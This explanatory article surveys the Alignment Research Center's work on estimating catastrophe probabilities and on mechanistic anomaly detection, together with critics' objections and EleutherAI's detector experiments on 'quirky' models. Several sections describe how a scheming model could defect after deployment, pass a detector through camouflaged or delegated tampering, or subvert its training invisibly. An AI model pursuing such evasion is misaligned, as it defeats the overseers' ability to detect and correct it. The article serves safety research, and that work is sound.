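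ARC's successes so far are mostly with random objects, which need no advice because training hasn't put any structure into them. One of the first problems was to estimate the chance that a random direction lies in all of many random half-spaces, each of which is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. This is also how often a random one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time, approximates the result with a simple polynomial, and calculates that polynomial's exact average at the end. Similar methods work for random logical formulas and for permanents of random grids of 1s and −1s.

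For random multilayer perceptrons, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses cumulant propagation. The proof it sketched in 2025 applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, in the limit of very large width, on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. ARC and the company AIcrowd have since launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve ARC's algorithms for such networks.

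Trained networks are harder because training can produce weights for which the high-order cumulants, which the method ignores, are the largest. ARC's first serious attempt was on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. The estimator receives tables of numbers that summarise the trained network, which ARC believes can be learned alongside gradient descent. It must then sum an infinite series based on these tables. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster method for other cases.

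Current AI models have many layers, all of them trained, and their inputs are nothing like random noise. ARC hasn't solved even random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and can in principle run any program. It thinks solving them might be major progress towards the general principle. The results so far show that mechanistic estimation can beat sampling in some cases, which wasn't obvious in advance, but they are weak evidence that it can do so for a network whose structure nobody understands.

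### A probability of catastrophe is not a verdict on one input

To use an estimator for safety, ARC imagines a catastrophe detector $C$ that examines an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. One could build $C$ from a group of AI systems that deliberate at length, which would be too slow to run on every output. Training would then have two opposing parts. One searches for a distribution $D$ of inputs that makes

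$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))]$$

as large as possible, while the other adjusts the model to make it as small as possible. $D$ may have to include inputs that nobody can produce. For instance, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that nobody has managed to factor. Testers can't show the model those factors, but ARC wants to train the misbehaviour out anyway.

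Structure can greatly reduce the number of samples the estimate needs. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Their joint probability is $10^{-18}$, so estimating it by running the whole system would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. However, if a schemer makes all three conditions hold together on one input in a billion, the true probability is a billion times the estimate, and the advice would have to reveal that link to correct the error.

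Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough for rare events. If catastrophes happen on one input in a billion, an estimator that only has to match a million samples could always output zero and still meet the accuracy condition, because its squared error would be $10^{-18}$ and the condition allows about $10^{-15}$. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks. The safety case depends on that expectation, which goes beyond the principle itself.

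Even a perfect estimate would give only the average risk over a distribution. A developer could use it to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, or as a target for further training, but not to determine whether the diamond in today's footage is real, which is the question MAD is meant to answer. The average also counts only the outputs that $C$ classifies as catastrophic. If the model can fool $C$ with doctored footage, the diamond can be gone even when the estimated probability of a detected catastrophe is tiny and accurate.

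ARC would use MAD to fill this gap. In the sketch from the Alignment Research Center, developers first make $C$ robust enough that the model can fool it only by deliberately trying to. They then find an explanation of why $C$ normally returns 0 on the training distribution, and build an anomaly detector $A$ that returns 1 when $C$ returns 0 for an unusual reason. Training would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)), A(x)\}\big],$$

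so the model has to avoid both recognised catastrophes and outputs that pass for the wrong reason. But nobody has an algorithm for $A$. Recording structure during training might supply the explanation that MAD needs, but it doesn't show how to attribute a single output to one part of that explanation.

### "Barack" followed by "Obama"

ARC recommends David Matolcsi's critical posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. His biggest worry in the first post is about facts that have no explanation inside the model. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name won an election, which in turn has causes going back through history. None of this is in the network. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and says an explanation has to take them as given.

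It is hard to decide which regularities to leave unexplained. One regularity in the training data is that the model behaves nicely whenever a tester asks it to. If the explanation includes this as a brute fact, it can't reveal that the model is only pretending.

The ARC researcher who defended the intermediate goal of a formal framework counted this among the most serious objections, along with false alarms in MAD and the danger that the estimator's errors could obscure very small probabilities. Matolcsi answered that even the framework would need to handle empirical regularities before anyone could apply it to arbitrary networks. The researcher eventually agreed, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He or she still didn't think the problem was harder than formalising explanations, but accepted that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

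One possible solution is to make the whole setup formal. One neural network could generate the inputs from random noise and another could detect catastrophes, so that the probability of catastrophe becomes a purely mathematical quantity. Matolcsi replied that the generator would itself have learned from real data, so explaining its behaviour raises the same problem. Another commenter suggested that explaining the generator might add little to the work of training it, but accepted that this didn't remove the difficulty.

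In 2026, the researcher who returned to ARC gave a bolder answer, saying that ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. When Matolcsi wrote his post, ARC was willing to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. The researcher agreed that this was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" might then count as inexplicable too. Under the new goal, an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing its queen hurts a chess program's chances against a given opponent, and be more accurate than playing out games. It may rely on observation only for facts about data from an unknown source.

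No analysis of a chatbot's weights can show how many users will ask for help with homework and how many for advice about relationships. ARC accepts sampling for facts like these about the outside world, unless someone has poisoned the data. We can combine sampling to learn about the data with mechanistic analysis of the model. Suppose $x$ follows a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we want to estimate the average of $x^2$ from 100 samples. If the true mean is 1, averaging the 100 values of $x^2$ gives an expected squared error of 0.06. Using the samples only to estimate the mean $\mu$, and then calculating $\mu^2 + 1$, reduces the error to about 0.04.

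This still leaves the question of which facts count as facts about the data. The returning researcher's answer is to prefer the simplest ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, while "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because it refers to everything the model does. When simpler facts explain the same data, no sensible learning method would adopt the hypothesis that the data contain only cases in which the model behaves nicely.

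That is a better answer than drawing a line by hand, and it doesn't exempt "the model behaves nicely". But it is untested, and the researcher admitted that separating facts about the data from tests of the model's own machinery still takes real work. This seems hardest when a model learns from the results of its own actions, since the data then depend on the model.

### What should the explanation spend its effort on?

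Matolcsi's next objection assumes that the search for explanations is limited to some fraction of the computation used for training. Suppose a model has learned both that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity would be better by most standards. But a search that rewards such connections could use all its computation rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model doesn't use, and never find the reasoning behind a deception.

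One commenter defended ARC's plan by comparing it with ordinary training. Gradient descent somehow memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" but compresses many facts about falling fruit into something more general, though nobody specifies which facts to memorise and which to compress. If the search for explanations ran in parallel and made the same choices, it would treat as basic only what is basic in the model. Deliberate deception wouldn't be basic, because it follows from the model's goals and its beliefs about its situation.

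Matolcsi isn't convinced. He can see why training finds a useful picture of the world, since it favours simple models that fit the data. But a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out scheming. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming reliably, even if that didn't simplify the explanation or affect the model's performance. It would also have to ignore the many other details that don't affect performance. He sees no way to build in a preference for uncovering scheming over those details.

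ARC had also considered using the catastrophe detector to direct the search. A weaker but trusted model, given a long time to think, might recognise catastrophic actions by a stronger model. One could treat the two models as a single system, ask why it so rarely reports a catastrophe, and work backwards to the parts of the stronger model that matter. Matolcsi thinks this might help in theory, but says ARC had no plan for working backwards through the detector.

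The 2026 reply claims that ARC no longer needs to allocate effort in this way. The explanation should now capture all of the model's structure, whatever question people later ask about it. The estimator handles unstructured details by computing for longer, much as it ran the 100-bit circuit on all 1,024 combinations of ten bits. ARC still has to allocate some effort when deciding which facts about the data to learn, but it hopes that learning everything needed to predict the model's training loss will cover at least everything the model could have learned.

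This removes one problem, but as the reply acknowledges, the plan now depends on the stronger claim that an explanation about as large as the network can capture all of the network's structure. ARC expects this because it thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for a network to have far more structure than it has room for. That argument is philosophical, and ARC has too little experience with trained networks to test it.

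A more practical test is to explain networks that perform well-defined tasks, where everything is computation. ARC has studied small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, aiming to calculate their accuracy without sampling. Matolcsi says he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several networks trained on different tasks of this kind. The returning researcher expects that if ARC's plan fails, it will probably fail on these tasks too, which would at least reveal the failure early.

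### Models that nobody watched

Recording structure during training works only if it begins with pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text, because much of what the model knows comes from that stage. Developers usually train the model for specific tasks afterwards. ARC would first try to explain why the model predicts text so well, and would later adapt that explanation to show why the model's plans keep the diamond on camera. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, because training adapts the model itself in the same way, but he finds the prospect of a fully general explanation daunting.

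He also imagines ARC offering its finished method to a company that no longer trains models from scratch and only adapts a base model from 2024, whose formation nobody recorded. As he understands ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to start again with a new model. That would cost much more than the small surcharge ARC hopes for. The same problem affects anyone who downloads a finished model, so recording is a method for developers rather than outside inspectors.

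### Structure that appears when the model runs

A record of training also can't include structure that didn't exist until later. The Matching Sampling Principle requires accuracy only on average over random contexts. ARC explains that it can't require accuracy on every context because a context might contain a program that the network then runs. The explanation was written before anyone chose the context, so it can't describe that program's structure, and without that description nobody should expect an accurate estimate for every possible program.

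This matters for the worst case because a planner or an attacker doesn't choose contexts at random. A capable language model can also create new structure while it runs, by writing long chains of reasoning or code and then acting on them. ARC allows extra advice about a specific question, but somebody would have to find it after training, without the help that watching training was supposed to provide.

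Outside tools raise a similar difficulty. If a model solves problems by running code or searching the internet, an explanation of its success has to cover why those tools work. ARC originally answered that the explanation need only cover as much as the model knows. Matolcsi couldn't see how this fits with explaining the model's actual success rather than its beliefs about its success. The 2026 reply is that ARC does want to explain actual success, using learned facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator returns correct results.

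The hardest case is a model that builds another AI or hires people to do the work. The only short explanation of why the plan succeeds may be that they are competent and want to do what they were told, but this fits tampering as well as honest work. The returning researcher agreed with Matolcsi about this danger and said that the first AI would be uncertain about the second one too. ARC's answer is to develop good alignment techniques that automated researchers, like human ones, can use on the systems they build.

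## What if the model designs its tampering to look normal?

A thief who only has to fool a camera can replace the diamond with a good fake. A MAD detector makes this harder because it also checks why the picture stayed the same. In the post that introduced MAD, the Alignment Research Center suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If so, even camouflaged tampering, which is designed to look normal to both the sensors and the detector, would leave something to detect.

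To get the same picture with a fake, the thief has to copy the diamond's appearance, which nobody did in the trusted cases. A better fake doesn't remove this step, since an atom-for-atom replica takes more copying than a crude one.

If a robber found a way to keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano would be inclined to say the robber hadn't stolen it. That makes the claim partly a matter of definition. He adds that the wording ultimately doesn't matter, because the real concern is situations in which people appear to be safe. He thinks the same argument applies to those situations, but doesn't spell it out.

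### Where the copying happens

The argument depends on somebody copying the diamond within the events that the predictor describes. An example from Mark Xu's interview with Filan shows that this needn't happen. A robber is on his way, and a predictor receives the positions of five levers, which are all off. Turning on levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops him. Lever 4 switches on one of the two sensors that indicate a diamond, and lever 5 switches on the other. Turning on each lever costs a dollar, so a search for the cheapest way to get both sensors on will find levers 4 and 5, not the wall.

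The search tried different settings until the readings looked right, without anyone studying the diamond or building anything to resemble it. The search ran outside the predictor, so a detector that inspects only the predictor would miss it. The detector therefore can't rely on finding a copying step. It has to detect that the normal cause of the readings is missing, which can also happen when an AI protects the diamond in a new way.

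Even when the mechanism differs, an efficient detector may not be able to find the difference. In the theorem about obfuscated circuits, the backdoored program contains one wrong bit, and no efficient defender can detect it, even when given the trigger. The Fermat test is a milder case, since it passes primes and Carmichael numbers for different reasons, but its result doesn't show which reason applies. The replica argument gives some reason to think that tampering always uses a different mechanism, but not that we can always detect the difference.

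### A planner that keeps whatever the detector passes

ARC proposes choosing plans for which the diamond appears safe and the detector finds nothing abnormal. Plans are then selected partly for passing the detector. Suppose a search tries random plans until one produces good footage and passes a detector that catches 99% of tampering and never raises a false alarm. The table shows what might happen for every million plans it could try.

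| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest plans that work | 10,000 | 10 |
| Tampering plans with good footage | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tampering plans that the detector passes | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the chosen plan is tampering | 1% | 91% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but honest solutions have become rare, so the few cases of tampering it misses now make up most of what passes. The Alignment Research Center illustrated this danger with a search for primes that ends in a Carmichael number.

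Running the same detector again wouldn't help, because every tampering plan that passed once would pass again. A second detector that independently missed 1% of plans would reduce the 100 plans to about one, and the risk on the hard task to about 9%. But if both detectors rely on the same idea of normal, they will probably miss many of the same plans. A planner could also raise the risk by trying plans similar to one that passed, instead of searching at random.

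Training can also favour tampering that looks normal. When the detector flags something, Xu would take the system offline, have people investigate, and retrain the system if it misbehaved. Christiano proposes much the same, but notes that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case well enough to supply a correct answer. Retraining also removes the misbehaviour that the detector caught but may leave the misbehaviour it missed.

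Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes a more general version of this problem in *Returning to ARC*. Penalising bad behaviour may produce a model that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made this failure look more likely. A penalty for mechanistic anomalies would have the same weakness unless the detector had very few blind spots.

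The Alignment Research Center's plan to train against both a catastrophe detector $C$ and an anomaly detector $A$ offers some protection, because it includes a search for inputs that set off either detector. That search would expose a model that behaves well on ordinary inputs but sets off a detector on unusual ones. But if the model tampers in a way that neither $C$ nor $A$ detects, both return 0, which gives the search no signal to follow towards that input. The scheme therefore depends on $A$ being reliable before training against it begins.

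### Who commits first?

How much an adversary can exploit a detector depends on who has to make the last choice. Let $V(d, m)$ be the probability that detector $d$ beats model $m$. Then

$$\max_d \min_m V(d,m) \;\le\; \min_m \max_d V(d,m).$$

On the left, the defender commits to a detector, and the adversary then picks the worst model for it. On the right, the adversary commits to a model first, and the defender picks the best detector for it. Choosing second is never a disadvantage, and it can decide the outcome.

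Suppose tampering must leave a trace in one of 100 places in a network, and a detector can watch ten of them. An adversary who knows which ten can use one of the other 90 and avoid detection. If the adversary has to commit first and the defender can find out which place the tampering uses, the defender can always catch it. If the defender picks ten places at random and keeps them secret, the detector catches one attempt in ten. Secrecy helps, but less against an adversary that can submit many plans and see which ones pass.

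A defender can commit to a general method without committing to a finished detector. In the defendability game, for example, the attacker knows the method in advance, but the defender applies it to the particular function the attacker chose. Similarly, ARC hopes that every model has some efficient program for telling its mechanisms apart, and that program can be different for each model. But the theorem about obfuscated circuits shows that adapting the detector to the model isn't always enough.

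Christiano's original post on MAD proposes a practical version of this contest, in which the defender must commit to an algorithm before an attacker chooses how to plant a backdoor. He expects this to make the defender's task quite difficult, but he would take reliable wins as meaningful evidence that we can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

In the vault example, the order of events is unfavourable for detection, because developers train the predictor and build its detector before the planner starts searching for a plan. Whether a schemer has the same advantage is less clear. It may know from published research how MAD works, but that doesn't give it control over its own weights. Choosing which internal mechanism produces an answer may be much harder than choosing what to say or what reasoning to write down.

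This is some comfort, but training could produce a well-hidden mechanism without the model planning it. If developers keep the detector's verdicts out of training, then training at least doesn't directly push the weights to avoid detection. Training against the detector changes the model it was built for, so developers would also have to update the detector's explanation of that model. ARC's plan to build explanations alongside training would allow this, but it has to add little computation.

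### Defecting for the usual reason

Matolcsi raises a different problem that doesn't depend on camouflage. A schemer behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and betrays people after deployment because that now helps it gain power. Both behaviors serve the same long-term goal. If "the usual reason" includes that goal, the betrayal happens for the usual reason and the detector has nothing to flag.

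Christiano's answer is that a detector should look at what makes the model's outputs vary. Take the network that predicts videos accurately in training because it wants to survive and make paperclips. Let $b$ be what it believes a video will show, and $g$ the answer that would best serve its plans if it were free to lie. Let $s$ be 1 if it has decided to lie and 0 if it hasn't. Its answer is then

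$$y = (1-s)\,b + s\,g.$$

In training, $s$ is always 0, so $y = b$, and the answers vary between videos only because the model's beliefs vary. Its wish for paperclips explains why $s$ is 0, but not why the answers vary, because $s$ never changes. After deployment, the model sets $s$ to 1, so $y = g$. Suppose it believes that a gate is open, which we write as 1, but reports 0 because robots are about to go through. The explanation from training implies an answer of 1, so it doesn't account for the 0.

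Detection works if the detector's explanation covers how the answers vary and treats the model's decision to be honest as a fixed background condition. It doesn't work if the explanation is general enough to say that the model does whatever serves its goals, since that would explain the tampering too. Matolcsi accepts that some definition of "usual" may catch betrayal without flagging too many harmless new situations. But he never understood why ARC believes such a definition must exist, and he says the question is hard to argue about without an algorithm.

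He also points out that a schemer might already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion in training, in which case $s$ wasn't always 0. ARC's scoring method flags a case if any sub-explanation that accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the normal behaviour fails to cover it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.002 and the schemer decides 1% of its training answers strategically, choosing cases in which two answers look equally good to the people checking. Any explanation that omits this strategic route accounts for only 99% of the behaviour, short of the required 99.8%. Every acceptable explanation must therefore include the route, so a later betrayal that uses it can pass as normal.

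Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 would make the strategic route optional again, but the detector would then flag many more harmless cases. A finer notion of mechanism might also distinguish choosing between two good answers from giving a false one. Matolcsi suspects that any dataset diverse enough to be useful will contain some misaligned behaviour. If he is right, the assumption that the trusted data are clean fails for exactly the models that MAD is supposed to catch.

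Christiano's post also describes a predictor that suspects it is in a simulation whose creators want to influence predictors like itself. It predicts accurately in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it expects the creators to insert errors, and predicts those errors. The predictor isn't trying to deceive anyone, but Christiano thinks this should count as an anomaly for the same reasons as deception. That seems less certain, because the model's outputs follow its beliefs both in ordinary conditions and at the key moments. A detector would have to distinguish beliefs about the ordinary world from beliefs about the simulation's creators.

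### Cutting a plan in half

ARC's proposal to forecast the results of partial plans doesn't depend on recognising a mechanism, only on half-finished tampering leaving the sensors in conflict. The five levers make this easy to see:

| Levers turned on | What happens | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | The wall stops the robber | On | On |
| 1 and 2 | There is no wall and the robber takes the diamond | Off | Off |
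| 4 and 5 | The robber takes the diamond | On | On |
| 4 | The robber takes the diamond | On | Off |

Without lever 3, the honest plan fails and both sensors report the theft, whereas the tampering plan without lever 5 makes the sensors disagree. The test would also allow new kinds of defence, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has built a wall before.

Matolcsi complained that nobody had connected this test to ARC's theory of explanations, and this is still true. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that a version based on deleting parts of the explanation might make sense. Christiano still believes that explanations will let developers base training objectives on the causes of what they observe, but he says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently. He thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

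The number of partial plans is a smaller problem. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion partial plans, but simple cases support Matolcsi's view that an efficient search could find the revealing ones. If falsifying each of two cameras takes one action, a random half of the plan has an even chance of containing exactly one of those two actions. The chance that twenty random halves all miss the conflict is about one in a million. If each camera takes ten actions, a random half will rarely falsify either camera, but deleting one action at a time needs only 20 forecasts.

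A plan selected to pass this test would be much harder to expose. It could include a backup for every step, so that deleting any single action changes nothing. It could also link the two jobs so that neither camera shows false footage until both are ready. Every partial plan would then falsify both cameras or neither, so even a search through all billion of them would find no conflict.

Delegating the tampering can have the same effect even if the model doesn't design it to, because half of a plan to hire people or build another AI will probably lead to complete tampering or none. ARC's alternative idea of deleting parts of the explanation was never clear to Matolcsi.

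The Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms offers a more practical reply. Many plans for tampering are frightening only because they delegate the tampering to outside agents, so people could supervise an AI's actions closely for signs of delegation. They could also have friendly AI systems delegate the defence of the sensors in a similar way, though that raises the question of how to train those systems. Close supervision would make obvious delegation harder, but it would help less against an AI that influences people through a series of ordinary-looking requests, because the supervisors would have to recognise their purpose.

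A robber who tampers with the cameras himself also remains a problem, because deleting part of the AI's honest defence can then make the sensors disagree. He might threaten to tamper in order to get that defence blocked.

ARC had no solution to this. Ideally, the conflict would be blamed on the robber instead of the AI, but that requires an account of who caused what, and the method was supposed to work without one. Matolcsi considers this a somewhat serious shortcoming, though less worrying than the other problems.

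### Explanations that cite a goal

Delegation is difficult partly because we normally explain what people do by what they want. Matolcsi gives the example of food in a shop. He doesn't know where the shop buys it or how it gets there, but he expects to find it because the shop has competent employees whose job is to stock the shelves. He argues that there is no other concise way to explain such things in a world full of agents, so an explanation of why a plan works will also have to include goals.

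If an explanation cites too much, it becomes useless for detecting tampering. For example, one could explain the vault footage by saying that a very competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. That explanation is true whether the AI protects the diamond or falsifies the cameras, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

Filan put a similar problem to Xu. ARC's method for two sensors relies on a robber having to interfere with each sensor to falsify both, so the false readings don't share a cause the way real readings share the diamond. But if an AI reliably achieves what it tries to do, its wanting both sensors to show a diamond is a shared cause. Xu agreed that this is a valid explanation in a compelling sense, but said explanations have to be more detailed because wanting something doesn't make a particular action succeed. The explanation would still have to cover how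 the action affected each sensor.

Xu also said he found this area confusing, especially if the AI had been trying to make the sensors show a diamond all along. In that case, it is hard to know whether the trusted data are clean. One idea was to start with an untrained AI, whose random actions couldn't falsify all the sensors, and check whether the sensors show a diamond for the same reason once the AI is more capable. He thought the problem was simpler for a system that only makes predictions than for one that takes actions.

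His demand for detail works when the AI knows the details. But an AI that hires a competent team may know only that the team usually gets results. ARC's original rule, that an explanation need only cover as much as the model knows, doesn't help here. If the model doesn't know whether its team will guard the diamond or falsify the cameras, an explanation limited to its knowledge won't show which the team will do.

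Perhaps explanations could cite goals for some steps and not for others. Xu suggested that only the route from the diamond to the image has to be normal. If so, an explanation might say that the diamond is safe because the guards are competent and loyal, as long as it gives a physical account of how the diamond produces the image. But even that route depends on people, such as the technicians who keep the cameras working.

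An AI that helps those people also changes that route. Filan asked what would happen if an AI kept human observers healthy or made them better at noticing small problems. Either would be a legitimate improvement to the sensors, but might look like an anomaly. Xu's simplest solution was to leave improvements to humans and introduce them slowly. If people add a sixth camera to five existing ones, the detector would ignore the new camera until they had used the first five to collect new trusted data that include the sixth. This keeps the AI from redefining what counts as a normal image, but gives up much of the help the AI could offer.

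### When a slower model defines the right answer

Safe distillation removes most of these disputes about what is normal, because an anomaly is any case where the fast model $U$ and the slow, trusted model $T$ would disagree. The detector has no time to run $T$, but it should catch nearly every betrayal and raise few false alarms.

As Matolcsi understands it, ARC thinks it will certainly have to solve this problem on the way to MAD. There is some initial reason for hope. $U$ solved the same problems as $T$ during training, so some part of $U$ must be able to work out $T$'s answers quickly. A detector could find that part and compare its result with $U$'s output. Even if $U$ skips that calculation when it defects, the detector could run the part separately.

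The right part is hard to find. As Matolcsi pictured it, the rough idea was to look for correspondences between the two models' reasoning, and so locate the parts of $U$ that play the same role as parts of $T$. He expects this to fail even in realistic cases. $U$ might answer in a single pass through its network while $T$ writes out a long chain of thought, and it isn't clear which parts would correspond. If the models can also search the internet or consult people, their agreement is no longer a purely mathematical fact, because it depends on the information they get.

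In his chess example, $T$ is the minimax algorithm, which searches every continuation for the move with the best guaranteed result. He can't imagine matching a neural network's activity to parts of that search.

Agreement doesn't always require such a match, though. In the game of Nim, players take turns to remove any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can find the best move by minimax, or by writing the heap sizes in binary and leaving an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, that means reducing the 3 to 1:

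$$\begin{matrix}3 = 011\\4 = 100\\5 = 101\end{matrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{matrix}1 = 001\\4 = 100\\5 = 101\end{matrix}$$

The rule and the search agree, even though no step of the rule corresponds to a branch of the search. Any move from a position where every column is even makes at least one column odd, and whenever a column is odd, some move makes every column even. The empty table at the end has only even columns, so a player who always leaves every column even takes the last object. A detector that used the rule could spot a deliberate mistake at once.

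For chess, one might try to show that the network's evaluation of each position is consistent with its evaluations of the positions one move later. If this held exactly all the way to checkmate or a draw, the network would agree with minimax. But a real network is only roughly consistent, and small errors can add up over a long game. A schemer could also evaluate positions correctly and choose a bad move on purpose, so the detector would still have to find the evaluations inside the network. Nobody knows a rule for chess like the one for Nim, and a method that has to work in the worst case can't assume one exists.

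## What have experiments shown, and what can they say about the worst case?

ARC has no MAD algorithm to test, so experimenters build simpler detectors that learn what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted data and flag cases that depart from it. They test these detectors on models in which they have planted a second mechanism, so they know which cases should be flagged.

### Alice and Bob

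EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has run the longest series of tests. In December 2023 it published work on "quirky" language models, which answer as accurately as they can when a prompt names Alice but use an unreliable rule of thumb when it names Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a detector can't just look for errors.

A detector gives each case a score for how abnormal it seems. The usual measure of a detector, the AUROC, is the chance that a random anomalous case gets a higher score than a random normal one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for the 2023 experiment, but points out that a detector could have achieved this by detecting the word "Alice" or "Bob".

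David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, published in April 2025. They used 16 names that stand for Alice and 16 that stand for Bob, and fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on twelve sets of questions. For each set, the trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice names, while the test data contained only hard questions with the other twelve Alice names and twelve Bob names. A good detector therefore had to accept hard questions and unfamiliar Alice names as normal and flag only the Bob cases.

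### What the detectors measured

Most of the detectors used activations, the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another. The simplest scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance. If $a$ is the activation on a new case, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted data, the score is

$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

This measures a departure relative to normal variation. A shift of 5 counts as 5 in a direction where trusted cases have a standard deviation of 1, but as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 10. Another rule, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a case is from its nearest trusted neighbours with how isolated those neighbours are from theirs.

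Some detectors came closer to the idea of a mechanism by using attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing part of the model's internal activity, for example with its average, would change the model's choice between "yes" and "no". Others looked for features that never appeared on trusted data, or checked whether the model changed its answer when the question was rephrased. The rephrasing test did no better than guessing on Mistral, with an average score of 0.51.

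"Online" detectors had access to only the trusted data before judging a case, while "offline" detectors also had access to the whole batch of unlabeled test cases. A developer who has to catch the first betrayal needs an online detector.

The best online detectors averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, while the best offline detectors averaged 0.94 and 0.79. The table shows results for one online detector, the local outlier factor on activations, which was the best on Llama and nearly the best on Mistral.

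| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.915 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558 |

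Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. They think MAD may already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on hemispheres, science questions and sentence implication, so there was no anomaly to find, and its low scores on those tasks don't show that the detector failed. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but they give two different lists of them, and Llama's reported average of 0.76 is the average of all ten scores in the table. Without those three tasks it would be 0.84. The science questions were also an unfair test because "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy ones and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones.

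The failures on populations and sentiment are more serious, because Llama did learn the quirk on both tasks and the detector still did little or no better than guessing. With Mistral on modular addition, the detector separated the cases almost perfectly even though the model had barely learned to answer differently. The detector may have been responding to the type of name rather than to a different way of reaching the answer.

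Encouragingly for MAD, the detector in the table worked about as well on Mistral for questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (averaging 0.84) as for questions where they differ (0.81). It detected differences in how the model was operating even when the answer didn't reveal them.

### Why more detectors didn't help

Using a second detector to catch what the first misses is difficult, because a developer without labelled anomalies wouldn't know which one to trust. On sentence implication, a detector based on attribution patching scored 0.96 on Mistral, where the detector in the table did no better than chance. But the same attribution detector scored only 0.43 on sentiment. Simply combining activations and attribution didn't improve the results.

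Scores from most of the activation detectors were strongly correlated. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a detector that counted unfamiliar features. Their correlation with an attribution detector's scores was 0.60, so the two methods give somewhat different information. Even so, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat simple methods that use only activations.

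EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral and held Llama back to check them. *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging, because the model was unambiguously quirky on some of the tasks where detection failed. The best explanation for success was the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, relative to the overall variation in activations. These detectors work when a change of mechanism moves the activations a long way, which isn't guaranteed to happen. EleutherAI then made MAD a lower priority.

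A detector with a high average AUROC can also miss many anomalies. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal cases. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 then catches about 45% of anomalies, and one with 0.76 catches about 9%. Even at 0.999, a detector misses about 2%, which is a lot if a planner is searching for plans that pass the detector.

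### Testing what moves together

The strongest results so far come from Keenan and colleagues, whose 2026 method doesn't look at activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the model's loss, a measure of how badly it fits a given output, rises and falls on each case. Two cases that rely on the same mechanism should rise and fall together. The basic score for a new case $x$ is its average correlation with the trusted cases $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

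$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights and $\ell$ for the loss on the output that the original model gave. A low score means that the trusted cases don't account for the new one. If a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings, changes that damage its wing detector should affect all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but not a picture that gets the label "aeroplane" because of a hidden trigger.

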